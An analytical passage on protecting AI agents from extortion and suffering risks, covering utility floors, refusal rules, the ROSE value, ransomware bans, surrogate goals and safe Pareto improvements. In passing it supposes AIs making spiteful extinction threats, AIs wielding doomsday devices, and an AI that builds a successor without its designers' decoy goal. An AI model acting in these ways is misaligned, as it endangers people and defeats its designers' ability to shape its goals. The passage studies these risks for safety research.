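Writers on s-risks, the risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, commonly divide them into three types by cause. Agential s-risks come from agents that want to cause harm, and Baumann counts threats as an important form. Cruelty, revenge or an AI with a reversed goal could also cause agential s-risks. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of something an agent wants. Factory farming is the usual small-scale example. In a future version, an AI might run computer processes that are useful to it but can suffer. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes, such as that of wild animals, possibly on many planets.

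Nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from each of the three. One forum participant thought that an AI at war with humanity might commit itself to spiteful threats, and saw this as a substantial source of s-risk. Another doubted that misaligned AI accounts for most s-risk. If threats are only a small part of the problem, a floor meant to counter them has a correspondingly larger downside.

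Incidental s-risks challenge Armstrong's choice of z because they arise from indifference, which he thought could not push U below z. In his favor, an indifferent AI usually has no reason to keep people alive. The dangerous cases are those where sentient beings are useful to the AI, or where its goal refers to people but describes them incorrectly.

Forum participants argued over an AI, given the task of making people happy, that puts everyone in hospital beds, paralyzed and on a dopamine drip. One thought this would become hellish after a couple of hours. Another thought it sounded much better than extinction, because an AI that really maximized happiness would keep the high from wearing off. They also discussed an AI that maximizes smiles by producing them with electrodes forever, which one participant feared far more than dying. Someone replied that it would presumably make no difference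 to such an AI's goal whether the smiling people were brain-dead. These disagreements are partly about what the AI would do and partly about what makes a life worse than no life.

### How far down the scale goes

Paul Christiano, who worked on the GPT-2 experiments, discussed a way of measuring this in a podcast interview. The measure is how likely the best outcome would have to be for a gamble between the best and the worst thing one could do with the universe to be as good as a barren universe. He put most of his probability on an answer between 50% and 99%.

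His range can be translated to the made-up scale if, for simplicity, the present world at 0 stands in for the best outcome. Extinction is 100 below that. If the required chance is p, the worst outcome lies p/(1 − p) times 100 below extinction:

| Chance of the best outcome required | Worst outcome on the made-up scale |
|---|---|
| 50% | −200 |
| 90% | −1,000 |
| 99% | −10,000 |
| 99.99% | −1,000,000 |

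For someone who asks for 50%, a floor at −200 changes nothing, because no outcome lies below it. Asking for 99% gives the scale used so far. Someone who gives suffering enormous weight might ask for 99.99%. A 1 in 100,000 chance of the worst outcome then counts as 10, a tenth of extinction, but with the floor it still counts as only 0.002. The same floor can therefore be pointless, do little harm or do great harm, depending on the designers' values.

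### Small harms, multiplied

Views about suffering affect how often the world falls below the floor as well as how far. When a commenter brought up poverty, Armstrong answered that somebody would be multiplying the small harms on purpose. That answer does not cover incidental and natural suffering, where the number of harms can grow without anyone wanting it to.

Whether the harms add up to a disaster depends on what one weighs them against. In an example with invented figures, an empty universe has a value of 0 and each inhabited planet contains 3 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering.

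| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | Value of one planet | Value of 10,000 planets | Planets needed to reach −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +20,000 | never reached |
| 4 | −1 | −10,000 | 200 |
| 10 | −7 | −70,000 | 29 |

Someone who weighs the two equally sees a flourishing civilization, but with a weight of 4, the same civilization is far below a floor at −200, even without an accident, a bug or an extorter. Whether the commenter is right that the bottom of the scale is common in nature therefore depends on one's values. The claim doesn't require any single life to be extraordinarily bad. Forum participants suggested that natural selection wouldn't favor pain more intense than what already makes an animal do everything it can to avoid it. If so, the total suffering in nature would be large more because of the number of animals suffering than because of how intensely each one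 suffers.

An agent with a weight of 4 and a floor at −200 would behave very badly in this civilization. Suppose it can reduce the suffering on every planet by a tenth. Each planet's value rises from −1 to −0.6, and the total from −10,000 to −6,000. The agent sees no benefit, because both totals count as −200. Now suppose it could instead take an action with a 5% chance of ending all life, which would leave an empty universe at 0, and otherwise no effect. This has an expected utility of −9,500 according to U, much worse than the reduction in suffering. But the agent counts it as

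0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−200) = −190,

which is better than −200, so it chooses the small chance of extinction over a large and certain improvement.

No extorter can get anything from this agent by threatening to make things worse, because the agent thinks things can't get worse. To make it care about improvements again, the designers would have to put the floor well below −10,000. With a floor at −20,000, it would value the reduction in suffering correctly, but a 1% threat could again extract as much as 100. The designers could instead limit how much worse than the default any outcome counts, wherever the default is. That would protect the agent at any level of utility, but the agent would have to know what would happen without the threat, which the floor had made unnecessary.

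## 2020 onwards: refusing extortion while still bargaining

An agent can also keep its values and change only how it responds to threats. It still gives full weight to extinction and anything worse, so it does not neglect risks like asteroids and programming errors. But it has to protect itself from extortion by refusing, which helps only if refusal removes the extorter's reason to make the threat or carry it out.

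### Who is watching

In 2020 Armstrong distinguished extortion from brinkmanship, in which a negotiator demands better terms and will otherwise wreck the deal, hurting both sides. The payoffs can look identical, but the two affect onlookers differently.

Suppose Alice can ruin Bob at a cost of $500 to herself, and she has twenty targets like him. She demands $1,000 from each. One refuses, and she ruins him. She has lost $500, but the other nineteen now know that she will carry out her threat, and if they all pay, she collects $19,000. Ruining him is worthwhile if it raises each remaining target's chance of paying by more than about 2.6 percentage points. She might even hope that somebody resists. A target who has proved that he will never give in is still worth punishing, because it makes the others more likely to pay.

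A reputation for brinkmanship is worth much less. If Alice wrecks one business partnership to show she is serious, her other possible partners will offer her fewer and worse deals. Unlike Bob, they can avoid her, so they can credibly insist on fair terms. A reader asked about Walmart, which can dictate prices to small suppliers. Armstrong thought this was closer to extortion, since a supplier with only one possible buyer can't walk away either.

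He then considered four cases. With one extorter and one target, like the superpowers in the Cold War, there is nobody else to impress, so extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same, and he saw no best way to behave. With one extorter and many targets, extortion is effective and hard to resist. With many extorters and one target, the incentives are reversed. A government that faces many possible hostage-takers should refuse even at great cost. Paying would encourage the others, and a hostage-taker has no other targets to impress by carrying out the threat. With many on both sides, extorters want to look serious, targets want to look stubborn, and several patterns of behavior can be stable. An extorter may then attack a target for reasons that have nothing to do with that target.

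Extinction is hard to fit into this scheme because it can happen only once. If the onlookers are human governments, killing everyone leaves nobody to give in to later threats, so the extorter loses this reason to carry out the threat. It still has that reason if the onlookers are other AIs with something of their own to lose.

The target's calculation changes too. A government that refuses and loses a hostage may benefit later from fewer kidnappings, but an agent can't make up for the loss of humanity that way. Take the made-up scale with extinction at −100, and suppose that fifty extorters would threaten extinction if they expected the agent to give in. Each demands 0.5 and, if refused, has a 1% chance of carrying out the threat. Giving in to all of them loses 25. Refusing them all brings a 39.5% chance of extinction, an expected loss of 39.5. Refusal is therefore the better policy only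 if it deters at least 22 of the fifty. That is plausible if the extorters consider the agent's reputation, but the agent has to estimate the number in advance, since it may not survive to correct a mistake.

### Accepting unfair offers just rarely enough

Refusing every unfair demand is also wasteful when two parties honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for a way to keep some of the gains from cooperation. In his example, you and another player can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. You each get 12 if you both always cooperate and 8 if neither of you ever does. The other player offers to cooperate in only three rounds, which would give it 14 and you 9. That is better for you than 8, but if you accept, everyone who can read your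 code will offer you the same deal.

Suppose the other player sincerely thinks a fair split is 11 for you and 13 for itself, while you think it is 12 each. Yudkowsky would accept a compromise such as 10 for you and 11 for the other player. Both do better than without a deal, but the other player gets less than the 12 you consider fair, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it considers fair. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

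Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get what the other considers its fair share. In the example, you would get 11 and the other player 12, which is better for both than Yudkowsky's compromise. A commenter objected that the other player would get 12 no matter what it claimed your fair share was, so only goodwill would stop it from claiming that you deserve 9. Under Yudkowsky's rule, every such claim leaves the player who makes it worse off.

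A later version of the rule uses chance instead of intermediate bargains. Suppose one player proposes how to divide ten units and the other accepts or refuses, and neither gets anything after a refusal. If five each is fair, the responder always accepts an offer of five or more. If an offer would leave the proposer with s units, where s is more than 5, the responder accepts it with a probability slightly below 5/s. For example, an offer of four leaves the proposer with six, so the responder accepts it slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then gets just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 units on average, which is less than it would get by offering half.

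| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance, just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | always accepted | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.56 |

A responder that refused every offer below five would average zero in the last four rows. The rule loses little when the two sides have similar ideas of fairness, but a lot when their ideas are far apart. If the responder believes it deserves nine units and is offered one, it accepts less than one time in nine. One reader feared that in complicated real negotiations the rule could waste almost as much as never giving in.

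The same reasoning covers threats. Let g be what the extorter gains, compared with a fair outcome, if the victim gives in, and k what it loses by carrying out the threat. The victim gives in with a probability p just low enough that the extorter loses on average, so

p < k/(g + k).

In one version of the game of chicken, two drivers get −100 each if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5, so tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each on average. Compared with the coin toss, a driver who commits to going straight gains 3 if the other swerves and loses 102 if they crash. The other driver can therefore swerve up to 97% of the time and still make the commitment unprofitable. Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses only $500 if she presses the button, so Bob must pay less than a third of the time to make her extortion unprofitable.

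The harm D to the victim does not appear in the formula. An extorter that threatens something ten times worse, but would lose no more by carrying it out, is no more likely to get its way. The rule therefore gives an agent one advantage of the floor without making it undervalue extinction. But if g and k are the same, the agent also refuses a threat of extinction as often as a threat to break a window. Against an extorter that gains twice as much from success as it loses by killing everyone, the agent must refuse two times in three. If the extorter has bound itself to act, the expected loss is about 67.

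Supporters of the rule reply that such threats will hardly ever occur, because the extorter gains nothing from them. That is true of an extorter that knows the rule, believes that the agent will follow it, and wants only what it demands. The number of exceptions the agent can tolerate depends on how much it would lose by giving in. If it would lose 20 in total by always giving in, the rule is better only when the chance that somebody commits to the threat anyway is below about 30%.

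How often the agent can give in depends heavily on k. A human extorter who would die with everyone else would lose enormously by carrying out the threat, so the agent can give in nearly every time. An AI that doesn't need humans may lose almost nothing, in which case the agent must refuse nearly every time. If the extorter's payoffs are completely unknown, the recommended policy is to refuse outright, which is hardest to accept when refusal could kill everyone.

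Onlookers can also defeat the rule. If pressing the button makes Alice's nineteen other targets give in, she gains $18,500 from pressing it. Her k is then negative, so no probability of refusal makes the threat unprofitable. Bob's refusals work only if the other nineteen follow the same rule and Alice knows it, because pressing the button would then not influence them.

### The ROSE value

Both of these rules need a fair outcome to start from. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), which is harder to shift with threats. In the simplest version, two players can pay each other money.

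Imagine first that Alice has the initiative. She picks a move, and then pays Bob just enough to choose the response that makes their combined total largest, instead of the response that is best for him. She keeps the rest. The most she can keep is

S(Alice) = the largest value, over her moves, of (the highest total after that move − the most Bob could get for himself after it).

S(Bob) is defined in the same way. If T is the highest total that the two can reach together, the ROSE value gives

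Alice: T/2 + (S(Alice) − S(Bob))/2

Bob: T/2 + (S(Bob) − S(Alice))/2.

This amounts to choosing a disagreement point and splitting the remaining gains equally. At the disagreement point, each player has what it would get if the other had the initiative, which is T − S(Bob) for Alice and T − S(Alice) for Bob. Unlike at Nash's threat point, neither player chooses a move to harm the other.

In the button example, with illustrative figures that are not Diffractor's, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, so T is 20,000. If Alice doesn't press the button, Bob's best result is 10,000, so she can keep the other 10,000. If she presses it, the total falls to 9,500 and Bob's best result to 0, so she can keep 9,500. S(Alice) is therefore 10,000, and so is S(Bob). Each ends with $10,000, whereas Nash's threat point gave Alice $14,750. Pressing the button weakens Bob, but it also destroys the money Alice hoped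 to get from him.

If Alice enjoyed ruining Bob so much that pressing was worth a net $500 to her, S(Alice) would rise to 10,500 and S(Bob) would fall to 9,500. Bob would then pay her $500, which is what she gives up by leaving him alone. So Alice would still be paid for a malicious taste, whether it was real or faked.

Diffractor pointed out a larger gap. The ROSE value blocks threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does, but not threats carried out only if the victim refuses a demand. If Alice arms a device that presses the button unless Bob hands over $1,000, his best option is to pay and keep $9,000, while the total is still 20,000. S(Alice) is now 11,000, and the ROSE value gives her $10,500 and Bob $9,500, so she gains half of what she demanded. If she demands everything he has, she ends with $15,000, slightly more than at Nash's threat point. Making the punishment worse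 doesn't help her by itself, but it does if it makes Bob willing to hand over more.

Blocking such threats completely would be awkward, because ordinary sellers use the same method. A commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and must either give it to a customer or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays one cent, because the baker loses nothing by giving the loaf away. To protect himself, the baker can call the customer before baking and agree on a price that covers the ingredients. He can also insist on his price or no bread, which creates a different game. When both sides must agree on a price, a widget worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer sells for $9, halfway between. "Nine dollars or no widget" and "a thousand dollars or ruin" both leave the other side one acceptable response, and the formula rewards both. Treating them differently would again require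 settling the default point.

Now suppose the conditional threat is extinction and each unit the agent concedes is worth one unit to the extorter. If the threat is certain, an agent that just compares losses would concede up to 100. The ROSE value reduces this to 50. For the worst outcome, at −10,000, the agent could still concede 5,000, if it had that much to give. A floor at −200 would limit the concession to 100, so a floor is still useful alongside the ROSE value.

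With more than two players, a rule can also give a player too little. Diffractor describes a group house that contains a bomb, which counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and paying it a dollar would make up the difference. Diffractor's first attempt to extend the ROSE value gave the bomb only slightly more than −1, so it would do better by exploding and would destroy the house. The final version guarantees every player at least what it can secure alone. An agent that protects humanity would need to offer the same guarantee, because an AI that prefers a world without people is not bluffing and will act if it gets too little.

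A negotiation can have several ROSE outcomes, so the players may have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor had not proved that a ROSE outcome always exists when the players can't pay each other. The ROSE value describes what two parties would agree on if both accepted it, so it can't stop an extorter that rejects it from carrying out a threat. Safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, are also meant to limit the damage from threats that are carried out.

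### Ransoms

Kidnapping gives some evidence on whether refusal deters. It resembles the case in which Armstrong expects refusal to work, because many kidnappers face one government. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions, using a model that lets the rate of kidnappings change over time. Terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

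Those figures show that paying does substantial harm, but they don't show which policy saves more hostages. Suppose there are 100 kidnappings if governments refuse to pay and 164 to 187 if they pay, and that a tenth of the hostages die when governments pay. Then 16 to 19 hostages die if governments pay, and refusing saves lives only if fewer than that die among the 100. If refusal doubles each hostage's risk of death, 20 die, so refusing leads to more deaths than paying unless the ransoms would have funded other killings.

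Sandler himself said that refusing does not keep a country's citizens safe. The US government refuses concessions, yet Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped since 2001. He thought many more would have been kidnapped if it had paid. Groups still kidnap Americans for publicity. Publicity weakens deterrence in the same way as Alice's onlookers do, because a kidnapper who gains by killing a hostage in public loses nothing when the government refuses.

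Critics of the no-concessions policy give this point more weight. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms* (2015), most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands, such as the release of prisoners, and ask for money only as a second choice. The Islamic State made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after their capture. It then reportedly asked for 100 million euros for James Foley, without seeming very interested in getting it. The Times of Israel reported that Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, called the evidence for deterrence "meager and unconvincing" at a conference in 2014. He still saw sound reasons for refusing, but thought that destroying the groups was the most effective way to reduce kidnapping. Brandt and his co-authors published better evidence two years later, but their estimates concern changes in the number of kidnappings,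 and the game continues after any single kidnapping.

### Ransomware and the exemption for threats to life

Ransomware gangs, which encrypt or steal data and demand money to undo the damage, are closer to the case with many extorters and many targets. In *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the UK Cabinet Office announced in December 2026 that hospitals, schools and councils will no longer be allowed to pay, and that infrastructure providers such as power stations face an "outright ban". Other organizations will still be allowed to pay. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government dropped an earlier plan to make victims obtain a license before paying.

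A law makes refusal more credible than a promise does, but it deters only gangs that take it into account before they attack. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a 2025 workshop at which some participants doubted that gangs would, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't specifically target Britain. British victims are probably less than a tenth of victims worldwide. Fewer than 30% of victims worldwide paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record, but attacks can be profitable even at that rate. If an attack costs $5,000 and the gang demands $500,000, it makes money as long as more than one victim in a hundred pays. The ban could also push attacks towards organizations it doesn't cover, as a security executive warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*.

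The hardest question is what a hospital should do if patients will die unless it pays. In the consultation before the ban, 43% of respondents wanted exceptions and 40% did not, according to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). Those in favor mainly cited threats to life, critical services and national security. The government noted the disagreement but did not decide whether to allow exceptions. The word "outright" suggests there will be none, at least for infrastructure, but the rules will depend on a forthcoming National Security Bill.

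An exemption for threats to life would save patients in an attack that has already happened, but gangs would also learn from it which attacks can still earn money. One organization raised a similar worry about a related proposal to restrict payments only above certain thresholds, because it expected criminals to tailor their demands to the thresholds.

Such an exemption has the opposite effect to a floor, because an agent that refuses all extortion except threats of extinction gives extorters a reason to threaten extinction. Suppose an extorter can threaten either a 1% chance of a loss of 20 or a 1% chance of extinction. It can get nothing from an agent with the exemption by threatening the loss of 20, but it can get 1 by threatening extinction. It can get 0.1 with either threat from an agent that has a floor at −10 and no rule about threats.

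## 2017 to 2026: redirecting threats to something harmless

Refusing extortion still leads to harm when the extorter carries out its threat anyway. Another approach allows threats to be made but tries to make them harmless if they are carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this approach in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's 2017 post introduced the term "surrogate goal" for a harmless goal added to an agent so that extorters threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner cares about.

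### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, an extorter says "pay me or I'll kill you" to someone who wants money but cares even more about survival. She adds to her utility function U a second function V, which makes her strongly averse to the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm, and she maximizes U + V. If V has enough weight, the extorter can get as much from her by threatening to make the sphere as by threatening her life. If she refuses and he carries out the sphere threat, she is still alive.

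We can make the same change to the button game. Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Suppose Bob comes to dread Alice burning $499 of her own money as much as he dreads losing his $10,000. Alice then does better to threaten to burn the money, because carrying out that threat would cost her a dollar less. The table shows what each of them owns at the end.

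| Outcome | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $499 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | Alice 11,000, Bob 9,000 | Alice 11,000, Bob 9,000 |
| Bob resists, Alice drops the threat | Alice 10,000, Bob 10,000 | Alice 10,000, Bob 10,000 |
| Bob resists, Alice carries out the threat | Alice 9,500, Bob 0 | Alice 9,501, Bob 10,000 |

Only the last row changes. Bob is no harder to extort than before, and Baumann intends this. If Bob gave in to the new threat less often than to the old one, Alice would earn more with the button and go back to it. If he gave in more often, he would lose more money than he does now.

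Baumann also considers a bolder version, in which the surrogate is something the agent's owner would welcome, so that carrying out a threat would do good. He thinks this version is particularly brittle, because the agent has to avoid working against the good outcome when nobody is making threats.

### Getting the surrogate right

A surrogate goal should not distract the agent from its other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so the agent can usually ignore them, and the designers could choose an even rarer object by specifying a temperature or an irregular shape. Alternatively, the agent could care about a sphere only if somebody creates it to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade, which brings back the problem of the default point.

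The surrogate also has to be separate from the original goal. If it were "prevent murder", a death threat would violate both goals. Even with a sphere, an extorter might threaten both to kill and to make the sphere. To discourage this, Baumann suggests making larger spheres count as worse, so that an extorter can strengthen a threat by making the sphere bigger. But V shouldn't get worse without limit if U has a worst outcome. On the made-up scale, the worst outcome a hostile agent could arrange counts as −10,000. If an extorter could threaten a sphere that counts as −1,000,000, a 1% threat could extract 10,000 instead of 100.

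Baumann's hardest requirement is that the surrogate be neutral towards the threatener, making threats neither more nor less attractive than before. A surrogate that makes threats less attractive gives extorters a reason to punish its adoption, as they might punish a floor, and one that makes threats more attractive helps them collect. A platinum sphere 42.82 cm across weighs almost 900 kg, so the cost of the threat would fall if cheaper mining lowered the price of platinum. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate similar enough to the original goal that the costs of the two threats rise and fall together.

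Extorters may also know things about their own costs that the agent doesn't. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann points out that an extorter might then prefer to threaten the original goal, even though the surrogate looks like the better target to the agent. The agent can allow for this by making the surrogate cheaper to threaten, but that weakens its bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the effect with Nash's bargaining solution. Let T be the harm to the target, C the cost to the extorter of carrying out the threat and α the threat's credibility. The solution picks the payment R that maximizes

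(αT − R) × (αC + R), which gives R = α(T − C)/2.

With α at 1%, T at 10,000 and C at 2,000, the target pays 40. If the surrogate costs the extorter only 1,000, the target pays 45. This would be a small payment to avoid the worst outcome, provided the extorter switches to the surrogate.

A threatener will switch to threatening the surrogate goal only if it believes that the agent cares about that goal. People usually infer goals from behavior, and if the surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres, an agent that ignores such spheres gives no sign of caring about them. The agent could spend resources on preventing them, but then the surrogate goal would interfere with its other goals. Baumann hopes that designers can build advanced AIs whose goals are visible to everyone.

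Potential victims who care about the same thing need to share a surrogate goal. In Baumann's example, a woman and her relatives all want her to live. If each of them has a different surrogate goal, the extorter can put pressure on the whole family only by threatening her life. The same problem would arise if many AIs and governments cared about human survival. A threat of extinction would work on all of them, but a threat to make a sphere would pressure only those that had adopted that sphere as a surrogate. Baumann sees no obvious way to coordinate on a shared surrogate.

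### The floor and the surrogate compared

Baumann mentions Armstrong's floor as a variant of the same approach and leaves the comparison to future research. The table compares the two roughly, using the made-up scale. It assumes that the extorter threatens the worst outcome, that the threat is 1% likely to be carried out, that the extorter believes the agent and adjusts its threat, and that V makes the worst sphere exactly as bad as −10,000. In the last column, the floor applies to both goals.

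| | No protection | Floor at −200 | Surrogate goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession limit | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Expected loss if the agent refuses, measured by U | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Counted value of removing a 1% chance of the worst outcome by accident | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2 |

Unlike the floor, a surrogate goal doesn't lower what an extorter can get. But an agent with one still gives accidents their full weight. Nobody has to decide whether extinction is bad enough to fall below a cutoff, and a mistake in setting V doesn't make the agent neglect an asteroid or a programming error.

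However, the concessions remain enormous. The limit for a 2% threat is still 200, so an agent with only a surrogate goal would accept human extinction to avoid a 2% chance of a platinum sphere, and redirecting the threat would not have helped humanity.

The surrogate therefore helps only when the agent refuses. Suppose every extorter demands about as much as the agent will concede, so that an unprotected agent loses about 100 whether it concedes or refuses. If a fifth of these encounters end in refusal, the surrogate saves an average of 20 per extorter and the floor saves 98. The floor is better if the agent loses less than 78 per extorter from the precautions the floor makes it skip. If extorters are rare and accidents are common, the surrogate is better because it doesn't make the agent skip any precautions.

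A surrogate goal combines well with a policy of frequent refusal. Under the rule that makes extortion unprofitable, an agent could face an expected loss of about 67 from a threat of extinction. If the extorter believed in the agent's surrogate goal and threatened that instead, the loss would be zero. But the agent must keep refusing only as often as before. If it refuses more often because it knows the new threат is harmless, extorters will return to threatening extinction.

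Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate before taking any step that extorters might want to punish, so that they aim the punishment at the surrogate too. This would help an AI that decides to give itself a floor. It would help human designers less, because an extorter can threaten them directly and people can't easily make themselves dread a harmless surrogate such as a platinum sphere.

### Would an agent delete its decoy?

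Yudkowsky independently considered a similar decoy on Arbital. His version adds a function W, under which the worst possible outcome is a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. Extorters would threaten to write the number. The decoy is also meant to reduce the danger if the sign of the AI's utility function is reversed, because an AI that tried to minimize its utility would fill the universe with such pieces of paper. This would kill everyone but be no worse than filling the universe with paperclips.

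W protects against a reversed sign only if it outweighs everything else the AI could do with the same resources. Otherwise the AI might write the number a few times and then use the rest of the universe to make people suffer. A generous margin makes this less likely but gives extorters more leverage. If the paper counts as −20,000, a threat with a 1% chance of being carried out can extract concessions worth 200.

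Yudkowsky concluded that the decoy would not work. The AI would realize that nobody would ever write the number if W didn't single it out, so the easiest way to prevent an event it considers terrible would be to build a successor without W. That successor would care only about the original goal, so threats and sign errors would again lead to the outcomes people fear most.

As a patch, he then considered basing W on a harmless event that would happen at least once in the history of the universe anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. The designers would have to choose the weight carefully, so that the AI makes a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting everything else.

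Baumann thinks designers could overcome the deletion problem by making the agent value keeping its utility function. Yudkowsky's objection also seems weaker for threats than for sign errors. If V matches U, deleting V only redirects the threats to something the agent dreads equally. The agent would be more tempted to replace the sphere with a new decoy. It might keep doing this indefinitely, and an extorter who had lost track of the current decoy could always threaten the original goal.

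### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party at least as well off no matter what their original strategies were. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) traces the concept to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

Judging whether an agreement is an improvement usually requires knowing what would happen without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether two people play chicken or receive $5 each, where the right choice depends on how they would play. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to settle the matter by tossing a coin. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by replacing every possible outcome with one that is at least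 as good for everyone.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of chicken in which the second player can also concede. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better for him. Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to let the words determine what they actually do. This gives them a new game:

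| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **"Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. If the first player writes "dare" and the second "swerve", they do so, and the first hands over 3 of the 8 units he receives. The other two outcomes work similarly. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged, but no outcome is worse for either of them and nearly all are better.

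The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Under this assumption, someone who would have dared in the original game will write "dare", even though a collision is now much less harmful.

A safe Pareto improvement can work without a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk's current research plan, describes agents that bargain as before but settle a failed negotiation with a simulated war instead of a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

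The improvements are not always available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 actions, and counted how often different methods produced an improvement. Methods like the written game produced one much more often when the players could pay each other. But payments made it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since they can shift the gains from one player to the other. Methods that change what the players' representatives care about, which are closer to surrogate goals, tended to cause less disagreement.

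### When both sides would agree

One side may reject an improvement that would benefit everyone if it fears that accepting will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, looked for conditions under which players would accept such an improvement. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts.

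In their example, two players each use a program to choose one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. This can happen when each player insists on their favorite slot because they expect the other to yield. To avoid this, the players can use renegotiation programs, which first work out what the original programs would do. If the original programs would choose different slots, and both renegotiation programs propose the same better outcome, here slot 3, they play that outcome. Otherwise they act as the original programs would have.

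A player loses nothing by using a renegotiation program if the other side doesn't punish it. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume each player is certain that, if renegotiation fails, the other's program will treat a renegotiation program exactly like the original one. Under this assumption, each player does at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one.

They still have to agree on an improvement. In a more elaborate version, each program names a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and the two play an outcome in both sets. With a similar assumption about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that both players are willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the meeting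 example, that lowest payoff is 1 for each player.

According to DiGiovanni's agenda, the result leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. Suppose an extorter demands a concession of 50 and threatens the worst outcome, so that refusing would normally lead to −10,000. With the guarantee, a victim who refused would end up no worse off than at −50. This depends on both sides using suitable programs that can read each other perfectly, and on the extorter having something to gain from avoiding the fight.

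The agenda also has an example closer to human extinction. Two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a share of 50%, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both try to take over without using a doomsday device, which is still dangerous but can avoid the worst outcome.

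Critics have objected that agents who know about such agreements will bargain differently. In one example, bandits normally come armed and a caravan gives in to them. Under the agreement, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan is supposed to give in as before, which spares the goods.

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

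For any fixed behavior of the caravan, the bandits do better unarmed. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits will order the caravan to resist, which leaves the bandits with −1 instead of the 3 they used to get. If the bandits foresee this and can commit themselves visibly, they will keep coming armed. Even if no merchant cheats deliberately, those who happen to hire tougher guards would do better over the years, until the agreement was worth nothing to the bandits.

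One of the 2022 paper's authors replied that the problem was known and can sometimes be avoided. For example, two parties could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them based only on the results of the harmless version of the game. The lawyers would then have every reason to bargain as if the harmless threats were real. The parties might still choose more aggressive lawyers, because a failed negotiation would harm them less, but it may be hard to tell which lawyers are more aggressive.

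### Teaching language models to dread burning money

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat.

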